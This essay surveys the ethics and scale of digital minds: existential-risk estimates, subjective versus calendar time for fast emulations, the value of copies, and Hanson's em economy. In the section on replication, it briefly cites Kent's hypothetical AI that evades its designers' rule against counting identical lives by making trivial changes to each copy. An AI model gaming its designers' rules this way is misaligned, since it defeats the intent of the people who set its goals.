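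Thorstad also doubts that the population will stay at ten billion. Global fertility has fallen from more than five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and many countries are well below two. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 and no more than 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. The entire later future would then contain less than a third of a percent as many lives as the benchmark.

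Thorstad makes a similar correction for space. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled settlers spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, but Thorstad argues that people would have little reason to leave a new colony until it filled up. If that takes a thousand years and the next star is five light-years away, the frontier moves at one two-hundredth of the speed of light, 20 times slower than in Tarsney's model. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so in the early stages the settlers would have reached about 8,000 times fewer stars by any given date.

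Fertility trends are a poor guide to minds that reproduce by copying, though. Thorstad leaves digital minds out of his revised figures partly because their populations might grow very differently, and he suggests that minds programmed to value expansion could be far more likely than humans to fill the available space. The demographic argument therefore lowers the estimate of biological lives in the later period and makes the total depend even more on digital minds.

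### If the risk falls

These results change if the risk does not stay constant. The "time of perils" hypothesis, as described in Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice*, is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, suggest that economic growth could help by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making people rich enough to pay more for safety. Settling several star systems might also help, since a disaster in one would be less likely to destroy the others.

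Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, uses this possibility to argue that Thorstad's corrections are too small to matter. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that humanity could ever reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10 percent chance that, after averting one catastrophe, it would survive long enough to get there. The value of averting the catastrophe then falls by a factor of 100, which makes little difference to a number like 10^30. To cancel such a number, somebody would have to be almost certain that the risk never falls.

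For a future on Earth, the reply depends on more ordinary probabilities. Let q be the chance that ten billion people soon reach safety and last for a million years, and assume that otherwise they face a constant risk of 1 percent per century. The expected number of later lives is then

q × 10^14 + (1 − q) × 10^12

This equals the benchmark when q is about 9 percent. Someone who thinks humanity has a 5 percent chance of lasting safety, and who rules out both space settlement and digital minds, should expect fewer life-equivalents after the era than the benchmark for the era itself. But if the safe future contains 10^30 lives, a 10^−17 chance of reaching it is enough to match the benchmark.

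Thorstad thinks there are good reasons to doubt the time of perils, partly because safety has to last. If the goal is an average risk of one in a million per century, a single century with a risk of one in ten uses up the allowance for 100,000 centuries. Each generation would have to limit its own risks for the sake of people it will never meet, and earlier generations could not force it to. This is a strong objection to assuming that risk will fall, but a much weaker reason to put the chance that it will below one in 10^17.

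### Estimates for other digital minds

Hanson's population is much larger than anything in recent forecasts of digital minds. Caviola and Saad asked survey respondents when digital minds would match the welfare capacity of a billion humans, and of smaller and larger populations, under the same assumption about the first digital mind. Of the 67 respondents, 36 specialised in digital minds or in AI research and policy, and only seven were professional forecasters.

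| Combined welfare capacity | Median time after the first digital mind |
|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year |
| 1 million humans | 2 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years |

The respondents disagreed widely. For a trillion humans, the average answer was almost 500 years, even after Caviola and Saad left out the people who answered "never". Those who expected fast growth pointed out that training a system takes far more computing than running one copy, so whoever made the first digital mind could immediately run thousands or millions of copies. Others expected energy shortages, weak demand or government limits to slow growth.

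The medians imply a thousandfold increase between the fifth and tenth years, or about ten doublings of six months each. If welfare capacity is a fair stand-in for human years of experience, the formula for growth gives a total of about 7 × 10^11 human years over the first decade. That is 7 × 10^9 life-equivalents, less than a thousandth of the benchmark. Hanson's trillion emulations also run 1,000 times faster than humans, so at their peak they would accumulate subjective years 1,000 times faster than the survey's trillion human equivalents. (Whether subjective years are the right unit is a separate question.)

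In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) counts AI systems with traits that make them natural candidates for moral concern. A system needs several, but not all, of lasting goals, a stable personality, general intelligence, and the abilities to learn and to act in an environment. Because Shiller avoids the question of consciousness, the count may include systems with no welfare.

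He estimates the number in two ways. In the first, he considers possible uses, such as virtual friends, tutors, game characters and office workers, and predicts how many people would adopt each. In the second, he projects the future supply of AI chips and assumes that a small share of their computing power goes to digital minds. That share is 0.01 percent in the moderate case and 0.1 percent in the optimistic case, which also assumes that the chip supply grows faster.

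| Year | By use: median | By use: 97.5th percentile | By chips: moderate | By chips: optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million | 14 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 63 billion | 2.2 billion | 249 billion |

The chip method depends heavily on how much computing one mind needs. Shiller bases these figures on Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023. If a digital mind needs a thousand times as much computing, the same chips support a thousandth as many minds. He expects the number of digital minds to depend less on computing than on whether customers want AI systems that resemble people.

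Many of these minds would also be idle most of the time. Shiller expects a virtual friend to run for about six hours a week, so 28 of them would equal one mind running continuously. If all 874 million minds in his median estimate for 2045 worked this way at human speed, they would produce about 300,000 life-equivalents a year. His optimistic chip estimate reaches 284 billion minds in 2050. If they all ran continuously at human speed, they would produce 2.8 × 10^9 life-equivalents a year, about 1/3,500 of the benchmark.

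A transition on this scale would contain far fewer lives than most versions of the later future. Even with a population of ten billion and a 20 percent risk of extinction each century, the expected number of future lives would be 4 × 10^10, about six times the life-equivalents in the first decade of digital minds in the survey. The transition can contain more lives than a small later future only if its population comes close to the top of Hanson's range. A trillion human equivalents could also match the benchmark if they lasted a thousand years, but by then they would be part of the later future.

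## Whether copies and faster minds count for more

The totals above measure life in subjective years, however fast a mind runs, and count a thousand copies of one person as much as a thousand different people. Both conventions can be disputed. Measured in calendar time, the benchmark's trillion emulations live 10^12 years, or 10^10 life-equivalents instead of 10^13. If extra copies of a person add little value, the total could be smaller still, because Hanson's trillion emulations were copied from about a thousand people.

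### Why speed seems to add welfare

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine an emulation running 1,000 times as fast as a brain and watching through a camera as somebody drops a coffee mug. The emulation finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while the mug is still falling. They ask how long a four-year prison sentence should last for such a mind. At that speed, four calendar years would be 4,000 years to the prisoner, while four subjective years would pass in about a day and a half.

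Most people feel that what matters in these cases is how much time the prisoner experiences. By the same reasoning, one clock hour of contentment for a mind running at 1,000 times human speed counts as 1,000 hours of welfare. Bostrom and Yudkowsky state this as the principle that when the duration of an experience matters morally, its subjective duration is what counts. They say they are formulating the principle, not arguing for it.

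In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen argues that the principle is much harder to defend than it looks. He focuses on pain but expects pleasure to work the same way. Everyone agrees that a longer pain is worse, but he asks whether *feeling* longer makes a pain worse if its intensity and its length on the clock stay the same.

Mogensen begins by separating felt duration from judged duration, which is how much time someone believes has passed. If a person is in pain for six minutes and always believes that it was five, the mistake doesn't make her any better off. So if subjective duration matters, it must be part of the experience itself, and psychologists have published very little about that. Fast minds add a complication, because an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would not normally feel that time was dragging. Mogensen therefore looks for whatever changes in a person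 when time seems to slow down, and asks whether some minds have more of it all the time.

### Two theories of felt duration

One candidate is the speed of thought. People in accidents often report that time slowed down. Mogensen quotes a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour. The car took a few seconds to stop, but the student felt that it took five minutes. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips explain such reports by proposing that the person's thoughts speed up while the outside world does not, and the person notices the difference. On this theory, an event feels long when a lot of thinking happens during it.

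Mogensen finds the theory plausible but doesn't see why having more thoughts would make pain worse. If two people have equally intense pains for ten seconds and one of them has more thoughts, the extra thoughts don't add to the pain. They might change its intensity, for instance by making the person dwell on it, but then the intensity explains the difference. He also doubts that any unit of thought would apply to very different minds. This is less of a problem when comparing humans with emulations, since emulations copy human brains and a human thought is a reasonable unit for both.

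The other candidate is the number of frames. Some evidence suggests that experience, though it seems continuous, comes in separate frames, like film. People who watch a spinning disc in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films because the camera takes separate pictures. Mogensen also cites an experiment by Herzog and colleagues with a stream of vertical lines. Two opposite sideways shifts in the stream cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. With three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the last two were closer together. This suggests that the brain updates what a person sees in windows of about 450 milliseconds. According to the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme, the felt length of an event is the number of frames it fills, so a mind with more frames per second lives through more felt time.

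Mogensen argues against measuring pain by counting frames of experience, because a mind with continuous experience seems possible. If a stretch of unbroken experience counts as a single frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for that mind than one second, which is absurd. This is a good objection to frames as a universal unit, but it is less damaging to a comparison between people and emulations of people, who would have the same number of frames in each subjective second.

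Mogensen considers two other ways in which frames might matter:

- A faster frame rate could reveal brief peaks of pain that a slower one averages out. If the badness of pain rises more than proportionally with its intensity, the peaks would add more than the troughs subtract. But this gives no reason to think that a steady pain would be worse.
- Consciousness might flicker, with a burst of experience in each frame and a gap before the next. A faster frame rate could then pack the bursts closer together and fill more of each minute with pain.

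The flicker explanation limits how much worse the pain can get. If each burst lasts x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds, closing all the gaps makes the pain worse by a factor of 1 + y/x. Bursts of 20 milliseconds with gaps of 80 would give a limit of five. To reach a factor of 1,000, people would have to be conscious for only a thousandth of their waking lives. The explanation also assumes that bursts stay the same length as they become more frequent. In an emulation, faster hardware would presumably shorten the bursts and the gaps alike, leaving the same share of each minute filled with pain. And as Mogensen points out, the explanation actually relies on clock time, since the pain gets worse by filling more of the minute.

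### Replaying the same life

Many people find subjective time compelling because of a thought experiment about digital replays. In Mogensen's version, tiny probes record everything Simone's nervous system does from birth to death. Engineers later use the recording to simulate her whole life. Some runs take less than an hour and others decades, but the same thoughts and feelings occur in each. It seems obvious that no run is better or worse than another for the person in it, and if so, clock time can't be what matters.

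A supporter could argue that the runs must be equally good because nobody living through them could tell them apart. Mogensen answers that this depends on which moments one compares. After ten minutes of clock time, a fast Simone might be at university while a slow one is still in her cot, so their experiences are easy to tell apart. Comparing moments at the same subjective time would make the experiences indistinguishable, but that assumes subjective time is the right measure, which the argument was supposed to prove.

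The supporter might require only that *some* one-to-one matching pair each moment with an indistinguishable one. Against this, Mogensen imagines a mind that feels a completely uniform pain for one second and has no memory beyond a few milliseconds, and compares it with the same mind in the same pain for two seconds. The function f(t) = 2t pairs every moment of the shorter pain with a moment of the longer one. The paired moments feel the same, yet the longer pain is clearly worse.

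Another argument for equal welfare is that every run performs the same computation. The standard mathematical model of a computer, the Turing machine, describes a sequence of states but does not specify how long each one lasts. Mogensen thinks it is a mistake to infer from this that time is irrelevant to experience. Critics have long complained that such models leave out time, and real experience takes time, so the model may be incomplete.

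A defender of subjective time can give up both arguments and still make a strong reply. The one-second and two-second pains presumably come from different amounts of brain activity, so they are a poor guide to cases where the activity is the same. Suppose two identical brains go through the same physical events, but one goes through them twice as fast. Each neuron fires as many times as its counterpart in the other brain, and both brains produce the same groans and the same memories of the pain. It is hard to see what the slower brain has more of, apart from time.

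Mogensen's complaint about models also applies here, because a list of events that omits their durations can't prove that durations don't matter. The case for equal welfare therefore rests on a judgment about the two brains, not on a theory of consciousness, though no theory supports the opposite judgment either. Mogensen says his argument shifts the burden of proof onto defenders of felt duration, which is weaker than showing that clock time is the right measure.

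Counting clock time also has strange consequences once operators can choose speeds. At the slow end of Hanson's range, a million times slower than a human, the benchmark's hardware could run 10^21 minds, ignoring storage requirements. Each would have about 32 seconds of experience in a calendar year. Counting clock time would credit them with 10^19 life-equivalents, a million times the original benchmark, and a total utilitarian would want to slow every happy mind as far as possible. The method of slowing also matters. A computer can slow a program by waiting longer between steps, and if nothing is conscious during the wait, the slow run contains the same bursts of experience spaced further apart.

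*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a more general defence. It contrasts a "container view", on which welfare is an amount of value located in the universe, with a "subject view", on which welfare has value only because it has value for someone. On the subject view, one can ask how much happens to the subject, and more happens to a faster subject in each hour. But the thesis acknowledges that it is hard to find where the extra value comes from if one examines each moment of a fast life separately.

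The dispute is mainly about experiences. A theory that values achievements would count a novel the same whether an emulation wrote it in nine hours or a person wrote it in a year. How to count some desires is less clear. If an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human wants its biological daughter to be happy, and she is happy for a year, it isn't obvious that this counts 1,000 times as much as it would for an ordinary parent.

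### What calendar time does to the totals

When life is counted in calendar time, the emulation era no longer outweighs a small later future in most of the cases where it did before. With ten billion people on Earth and a constant risk of extinction, the later future previously fell below the benchmark once the risk passed about 0.1 percent per century. With a benchmark of 10^10 life-equivalents, the risk has to exceed 50 percent per century for that to happen. Even under the pessimistic projection that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, the later future would contain two or three times as much life as the era.

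Someone who is unsure can average the two measures. With a 20 percent chance that subjective time is correct, the benchmark is worth

0.2 × 10^13 + 0.8 × 10^10 ≈ 2 × 10^12

life-equivalents, a fifth of the original figure. The larger number dominates, so moderate doubt about subjective time reduces the era's weight only moderately. The calculation assumes that an ordinary human year is worth the same on both measures, which seems a fair place to fix the scale.

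### Four ways to run a life

Copying raises a different problem, which Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, isolates with a thought experiment. Alice, Bob and a number of others are 21 years old and about to die of a disease that has spared their brains. There is just time to scan them, and each would have an equally good life as an emulation. The emulations live in rich simulated surroundings on a sealed computer, with no effect on the world outside and no knowledge of one another. The program is deterministic, and even the chance events in it come from a stored list, so every run of Alice's life would be exactly the same. An operator can choose between:

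- running Alice's life N times at once, on separate computers;
- running Alice's life N times in succession;
- running the lives of N different people at once;
- running the lives of N different people in succession.

Kent finds little reason to care whether the lives happen at the same time or one after another, as long as no disaster interrupts the series. The total view implies the same.

Whether to run many copies of one person, Alice, is a harder question. If each life has value V and values add up, N copies of Alice are worth NV, the same as N different people. But copying Alice is cheaper, because it takes one scan instead of N. With a limited budget, a total utilitarian should therefore scan one person and copy the result as many times as possible.

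Kent describes two intuitions against this. "Replication inferiority" is the view that N runs of Alice are worth less than N different lives. "Replication futility" is the stronger view that N runs are worth no more than one. The usual explanation for diminishing returns, that people tire of a good such as oranges, doesn't apply because nobody in the example can tire of Alices and no Alice remembers having lived before. Kent still finds it hard to believe that a universe with a billion identical Alices is as good as one with a billion different people. He adds that if somebody promised him an extra year of life as an emulation, he would feel little more gratitude on learning that the same year would run several times. A sense of fairness may also contribute to these intuitions, since Alice gets N lives while the others get none.

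Replication futility could be true for two reasons. The first is that the universe gains nothing from having the same life in it twice, even though each run is a separate experience. The second is that the runs are not separate experiences. If a conscious experience is nothing more than a certain pattern of information processing, perhaps two computers with the same pattern produce only one experience.

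Kent also finds a hint of futility in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit imagined a person dividing into two people, each psychologically continuous with the original, and concluded that this would be about as good as ordinary survival. He noticed that division would double the years to be lived, yet he seems to have given the extra years little weight and didn't explain why.

Any discount for exact copies must also apply to near copies. Suppose one of Alice's runs has a glitch that briefly changes the shade of a single point in her visual field. That hardly affects the value of her life, so it should hardly affect the value of the set of runs. If N identical lives are worth little more than one, then N almost identical lives must also be worth little more than one. Without this extension, the discount would be easy to evade. Kent imagines an artificial intelligence instructed to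 produce as many good lives as possible. It finds the life that takes the fewest resources to run and runs it everywhere. If its designers tell it that identical lives don't count separately, it makes trivial changes to each.

To close the loophole, the designers would need a measure of how far apart any two lives are, and a rule that gives a set of lives less value when they are close together. Nobody has such a measure. Kent warns that such a measure could become a pretext for valuing some groups of people less than others, and suggests that any sensible one might treat two present-day humans as infinitely far apart. It would be harder to say the same of a billion emulations made from one scan.

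### Two brains in the same state

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two identical brains have two experiences (Duplication) rather than sharing one (Unification). His main example is a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, making an exact copy of that brain creates no new pain, so nobody could object to making it on grounds of suffering, which seems clearly wrong.

Unification is also less plausible in a larger universe. Bostrom argues that if the universe is infinite, chance processes have almost certainly produced every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that every possible pain already exists, so nobody could ever cause another. Whether a person adds any experience to the world could also depend on events in distant galaxies. Your brain might start to produce an experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that has never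 occurred elsewhere, and stop two minutes later.

These arguments are against Unification, and some of them don't apply to Kent's other argument for futility, which accepts that the copies have separate experiences. The pain example still applies, because someone who thinks a repeated life adds no value has to explain why a repeated torture would be bad, or else apply the discount only to good lives. The infinite universe is also a problem, because if every possible life already exists somewhere, no new life would add anything.

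Bostrom next asks when one computer becomes two. He imagines slicing every wire and component of a computer in half lengthwise. At first the halves still work as a single machine, because current can cross between them to get around an obstruction. Once an insulator separates them, each half could respond to different inputs, and Bostrom thinks a second stream of experience begins at that point. Duplicating every component would not create a second stream if the signals merged again after each step, so emulations on hardware with built-in backups of that kind would not count double.

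Bostrom's position fits the total view. Unification would change how many experiences there are to add, while replication inferiority changes how they are added. A total utilitarian who accepts Duplication has to count Alice's billionth run in full.

### A discount for similar experiences

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by William MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney, develops replication inferiority into a formal theory. MacAskill's starting objection is close to Kent's. With fixed resources, the total view favours a future made almost entirely of copies of whichever mind produces the most welfare per unit of resources. MacAskill calls this a monoculture and thinks a varied world of excellent lives would be better. In support, he argues that most people, given an extremely long life, would choose a variety of wonderful experiences over one perfect moment repeated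 forever, even if they would never get bored.

On the saturation view, each kind of experience has a place in a space of possible kinds, with similar ones close together. A good experience adds value at its own place and nearby, but it adds less the more good experience is already there, and repetition cannot raise the value past a maximum. *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill's reply to critics, contrasts this with Unification, on which an exact copy of a blissful experience adds nothing, while a copy with one background colour changed adds full value. On the saturation view, both copies add nearly full value at first and less as their numbers grow, which avoids Kent's loophole without making a second Alice worthless.

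Elliott Thornley objects that replacing a uniform world with a varied one can make some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill accepts this, because he thinks the value of variety belongs to the world as a whole, like the value some people see in art or nature. The view therefore departs from the total view.

### Spurs

Most members of an emulated workforce would share memories with other members without being exact copies of them. Suppose an emulated lawyer with 40 subjective years of memories makes 1,000 spurs and gives each a different contract to read for one subjective hour. A headcount would include 1,000 lawyers who each remember 40 years of life, even though those 40 years happened only once. Counting subjective time avoids this mistake, because the spurs add only 1,000 hours, about a thousandth of a life-equivalent, however much they remember.

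Whether exact copies count separately hardly matters for these spurs. All 1,000 start in the same state, but they begin to differ as soon as they see their contracts. If that takes one subjective second, Unification removes 999 seconds from a total of 3.6 million, less than 0.03 percent, and replication futility for exact copies removes no more. Employers would also have little reason to give identical spurs identical work, since a deterministic program produces the same answer every time.

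Near replication could matter a great deal, depending on whether one compares whole lives or single hours. The whole lives of two of these spurs, including the past they remember, differ in one hour out of about 350,000, so Kent's argument about small glitches would make all 1,000 worth little more than one. If one compares only the hours, the spurs share a personality and perhaps a mood, but they work on different contracts and have different thoughts about them. Comparing hours seems better. If whole lives were the unit, a spur made from an older lawyer would count for less than one made from a younger lawyer, because the older lawyer's spurs share a longer past. MacAskill also leans towards experiences as the unit, partly because counting whole lives could favour people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones.

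A simple formula shows how much the benchmark could lose. Treat all experience that descends from one original as a single kind, which exaggerates the similarity, and let K be the most that one kind can be worth. Then n life-equivalents of that kind are worth

nK / (n + K)

which is close to n when n is small and never reaches K. With a thousand originals, each accounts for 10^10 of the benchmark's life-equivalents. If K is also 10^10, the era keeps half its value. If K is 10^7, the era falls to about 10^10, the same loss as from counting calendar time. MacAskill prefers a gentler curve, and he mentions the possibility that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to the maximum. The era would then lose almost nothing.

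### Discounts that cancel

None of these discounts affects the comparison between the two periods unless it falls on them unequally. If D_e is the fraction of the era's welfare that remains after a discount and D_f is the fraction of later welfare that remains, the ratio of later to era welfare becomes

(n_f w_f / n_e w_e) × (D_f / D_e)

When D_e and D_f are equal, they cancel. The table gives an example of this, then one example each of a difference in speed, copying and variety. All amounts are in life-equivalents, with the same average welfare in both periods.

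| Later future | Discount | Era | Later future | Later ÷ era |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds as fast as the era's | Count calendar time | 10^13 → 10^10 | 10^30 → 10^27 | 10^17 → 10^17 |
| Speed: ordinary humans on Earth for a million years | Count calendar time | 10^13 → 10^10 | 10^14 → 10^14 | 10 → 10,000 |
| Copying: every life runs ten billion times | Count exact repeats once | 10^13 → 10^13 | 10^30 → 10^20 | 10^17 → 10^7 |
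| Variety: one kind of mind, against the era's thousand | K = 10^7 for each kind | 10^13 → 10^10 | 10^30 → 10^7 | 10^17 → 1/1,000 |

If minds in both periods run equally fast, counting in calendar time makes each period's total a thousand times smaller and does not change their ratio. The choice would still matter in comparing either population with ordinary humans, whose years would keep their full value.

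A difference in speed can decide the comparison only if the later future is small. Even if all later minds ran at the top of Hanson's range, 1,000 times faster than the benchmark's, counting calendar time would shift the ratio by a factor of 1,000 in the era's favour, far too little to close a gap of 10^17.

Copying and variety have no such limit, because a civilisation with enough hardware can repeat a life as often as it likes. K has the same value for both periods in the last row of the table, but the later future loses far more because all its experience is in one kind of mind. Such a discount also makes it harder to value the periods separately. If the later civilisation reran archived emulations from the era, the runs in both periods would count towards the same maximum, so the value added by the later runs would depend on how many had come before.

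A monoculture is a plausible later future, since a civilisation that followed the total view would have a reason to build one. But even modest variety would reverse the result in the table. With K at 10^7, the later future would equal the era's total with a thousand well-filled kinds of mind, and would have a million times that total with a billion.

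## Whether emulated lives would be worth living

The totals so far are mostly based on the assumption that a year of emulated life is good for the emulation. If it were bad, w_e would be negative and every extra copy would add to the harm. Even people who accept most of Hanson's economics disagree about whether such a life would be good or bad.

### Hanson's case for a positive w_e

Although emulations would earn little more than they cost to run, Hanson argues that their poverty need not involve hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness, dirt or unexpected death. In his scenario, they spend their leisure in very comfortable and beautiful virtual surroundings, and they usually have a right to suicide. Most remember recent leisure, a long record of success, and agreeing to do the job they were copied for.

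Hanson also expects selection to favour people who like life as an emulation. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined an emulated contract lawyer who is offered the chance to be copied. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her, so she asks only whether the copy's life would be worth living on its likely wage. Many lawyers might refuse, but if even a few accept, wages fall towards the lowest that any of them will take, because each can supply any number of copies. The workforce then fills up with people "who value life even when life is hard".

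In *Jiro Lives Worth Living*, Hanson starts with the sushi chef Jiro Ono, who at 85 still preferred to work all day, seven days a week. Few people who saw the documentary about him thought his life had been wasted. Hanson then supposes, one step at a time, that Jiro is no longer rich, that he makes plywood instead of sushi, and that everyone else improves until he is only average at it. If he remains absorbed in his work, his life still seems worth living. Finally, Hanson imagines trillions of copies of a few hundred such people, working for near-subsistence wages.

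The steps are a fair argument that a good life doesn't require wealth, fame or being the best. But Jiro can close his restaurant whenever he likes, and none of the steps takes away that freedom or replaces a lifetime's craft with a one-hour task that somebody else chose.

Hanson also thinks that poor people, on average, have good lives. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) uses surveys to reject the romantic idea that people enjoy life just as much on very little. Such surveys can show that poor people are less satisfied than rich people, but not where the zero level lies, so they don't refute Hanson. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book, Hanson adds that a low wage is nothing like slavery and that emulations would live in what we'd consider luxury. Another commenter replies that once nobody is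 cold or hungry, further comfort adds little, and w_e depends mostly on what the work is like.

### Armstrong's exchange with Hanson

When the researcher Stuart Armstrong objected to Hanson's scenario in an online exchange, Hanson replied that Armstrong seemed to think the typical human in history had a life not worth living. He added that almost any competitive future contains a lot of "death" in a broad sense, but that whether individuals feel terror depends on how they think about it.

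Armstrong answered that he would rather past lives had been better than more numerous. He did not want a world with little individual choice, a great deal of death and possibly a lot of pain, and said he would accept a future without mathematicians, men or any copy of himself to avoid it. When another participant asked Hanson to compare his scenario with life now, Hanson welcomed adding "trillions of ems with lives worth living" to the billions of humans who would exist anyway.

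These answers address different comparisons. If the alternative is no emulations at all, the total view supports Hanson's answer whenever w_e is positive, however small. Because the view lets greater numbers make up for lower welfare, it leads to the "repugnant conclusion", a standard objection to it. If the alternative is fewer emulations with better lives, the total view may support Armstrong's answer. For example, half a trillion lives with a welfare of 3 are worth more in total than a trillion with a welfare of 1. Competition gives employers a reason to keep making copies as long as each one is profitable, and the resulting number of copies need not be the one that maximizes total welfare.

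### Fear and altered motivation

Hanson argues that pain would rarely be useful for motivating emulated workers, because employers in advanced industries almost never use it now. In a review for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. His counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, feared execution if they failed, and built a bomb quickly.

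Hanson answered that Soviet and Nazi slave labourers were not known for their productivity, and that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical work. He thinks the best comparison for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates with torture. Caplan replied that the labour camps existed mainly to crush enemies. He added that harsh quotas usually backfire because slave-owners don't know how much each slave can do, so they punish people who could not have done more. Someone who ran many copies of the same worker would have a much better idea of how much each copy could do.

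Caplan is right that the rarity of torture in modern offices is weak evidence about how workers who cannot leave would be treated. But Hanson expects few emulations to be slaves, since wages near the cost of hardware leave little profit in owning a worker. Caplan also weakens this objection with another of his own, that employers would copy the humblest and most uncomplaining workaholics they can find, because such people would need few threats.

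Even so, average welfare could be negative when most workers are free and content. Hanson warned in 1994 that if pirates stole one copy of an emulation, millions of copies might be tortured into slave labour. If an ordinary emulated life has a welfare of 1 and a tortured one has −100, the average falls to zero when one life in 101 is tortured. In the benchmark case, that is about 10^11 life-equivalents of torture.

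The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* of *The Age of Em*, worries more about changes to the workers' minds. Alexander thinks employers would use the small adjustments that Hanson allows to give every worker the equivalent of a permanent stimulant, limited to the brain areas that help concentration. Employers might also control the brain's reward centres, in which case a worker might never want to think about anything except the current task. Alexander concedes that it's hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people who are really happy working eighteen hours a day. He objects because people value other things too, and he doubts that such workers would be doing anything interesting with their consciousness.

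Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that employers would lose by removing much of this. Breaks raise productivity for reasons that seem to have little to do with motivation, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love and sex help people form and keep relationships. These are good reasons to leave long-lived managers and specialists much as they are, but they apply less to spurs, who do most of the work. A spur that reads one contract for an hour and then ends has much less use for daydreams or relationships.

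### Wanting to live and having a good life

Much of Hanson's case rests on what emulations want. They agree to copying, they choose to go on living, and they say they are glad to exist. Normally this would be good evidence that their lives are worth living, because people tend to avoid lives that are bad for them. It is weaker evidence here because employers have selected the emulations for having those wishes.

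Even without such selection, people often want things they don't expect to enjoy. *The Opposite of What Robin Says*, a post by Caplan, quotes research in which people expected to choose money over sleep, friends and family even though they thought it would make them less happy. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) ran a laboratory experiment on how people want to redistribute money, and surveyed people about important economic decisions. They found that measures based on choices alone get welfare wrong, because preferences change with the options available, and that happiness and satisfaction don't capture all of welfare. Asking emulations how they feel would therefore not be enough to establish whether their lives were worth living.

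Wanting to continue a life is also different from judging that it was worth starting. One participant in the Armstrong exchange, a translator, had a husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward to, and did not want to die, but could not see why anybody would want to create a second person to live the same 56 years. Another participant knew several people who did not consider their lives worth living but stayed alive to make the world better. Emulations who felt loyal to their teams might do the same.

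A simple model shows how selection widens the gap. Suppose that at the going wage, emulated life would have an average welfare of −2 across everyone whom employers might copy. Each person's judgement of that life equals its true welfare for them plus an error, and both vary independently along bell curves with the same spread. On average, then, half of any difference from the typical judgement is real and half is error. For people whose judgement is j, the expected welfare is

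w = −2 + (j + 2)/2

People who think the life is just worth living have j = 0, and their average welfare is −1. They would agree to be copied, but on average they would be wrong that the life is worth living. People with j = 4 would also overestimate their welfare, but it would still average +1. Selecting for willingness finds people with better lives, but their average welfare rises only half as much as their estimates of it.

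Which group fills the workforce depends on what stops wages from falling. In his 1994 article, Hanson considers the possibility that wages stop falling when almost no capable worker will accept less. The last workers copied would then be close to j = 0. If wages reach the cost of hardware first, the workers may be well above their own minimum. *The Age of Em* puts wages near the cost of hardware, which is the better case for w_e.

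Workers' reports could also leave out the worst periods. Hanson suggests that employers may replace a depressed emulation with a version saved before the depression began. The restored worker could sincerely describe a happy life, because the unhappy months belonged to a copy that no longer exists. For the same reason, a right to suicide is weaker evidence that workers' lives are worth living if an operator can restart a worker who uses it from an archived copy.

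Remembered leisure can mislead in another way. Alexander describes a scheme in which one emulation takes a holiday every day, while each morning its employer makes a thousand copies, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays. If a day of holiday is worth 1 and a day of work −0.01, a copy with a year of holidays behind it would put its life at about 365, which is correct for the life it remembers. But each day of the scheme adds one holiday and a thousand days of work, for a total of 1 − 10 = −9, and the copies' happy memories improve that total only if they make the work more pleasant.

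Such a scheme also ends a thousand lives a day. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that rapid turnover would add to the harm if death is bad in itself, and not only because it prevents further life. The total view already accounts for the years a deleted worker never lives, because they add nothing to the sum, so subtracting them would count the loss twice. A separate harm from death itself would be a new term in the sum. If that harm were as large as the value of one pleasant hour, it would cancel the whole contribution of a spur that lives only for that hour.

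### Hedonism, desires and objective goods

How much these gaps matter depends on which theory of welfare is right. Hedonism counts only pleasure and suffering, desire theories count whether people get what they want, and objective-list theories count goods such as friendship and achievement, whose value does not depend entirely on how people feel about them. The table applies each theory to four kinds of worker.

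| Worker | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective-list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves the job and does it well | Positive | Positive | Positive, though without goods such as raising children |
| Wants only to work, but feels very little | Near zero | Positive | Depends on the work |
| Does dull work while an employer stimulates pleasure | Strongly positive | Positive if the worker wants this | Low, since pleasure is almost the only good |
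| Does brilliant work out of fear | Negative | Negative if the wish to escape is strong enough | Mixed: achievement without freedom |

Desire theories fit Hanson's argument best, because they imply that a worker selected for wanting the job is better off doing it. Some versions exclude desires that seem unreasonable, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass, or require the person to endorse the desire on reflection. The ambitions of Hanson's workers could often pass these tests, since they come from real human lives, but a craving installed by an employer would be harder to defend.

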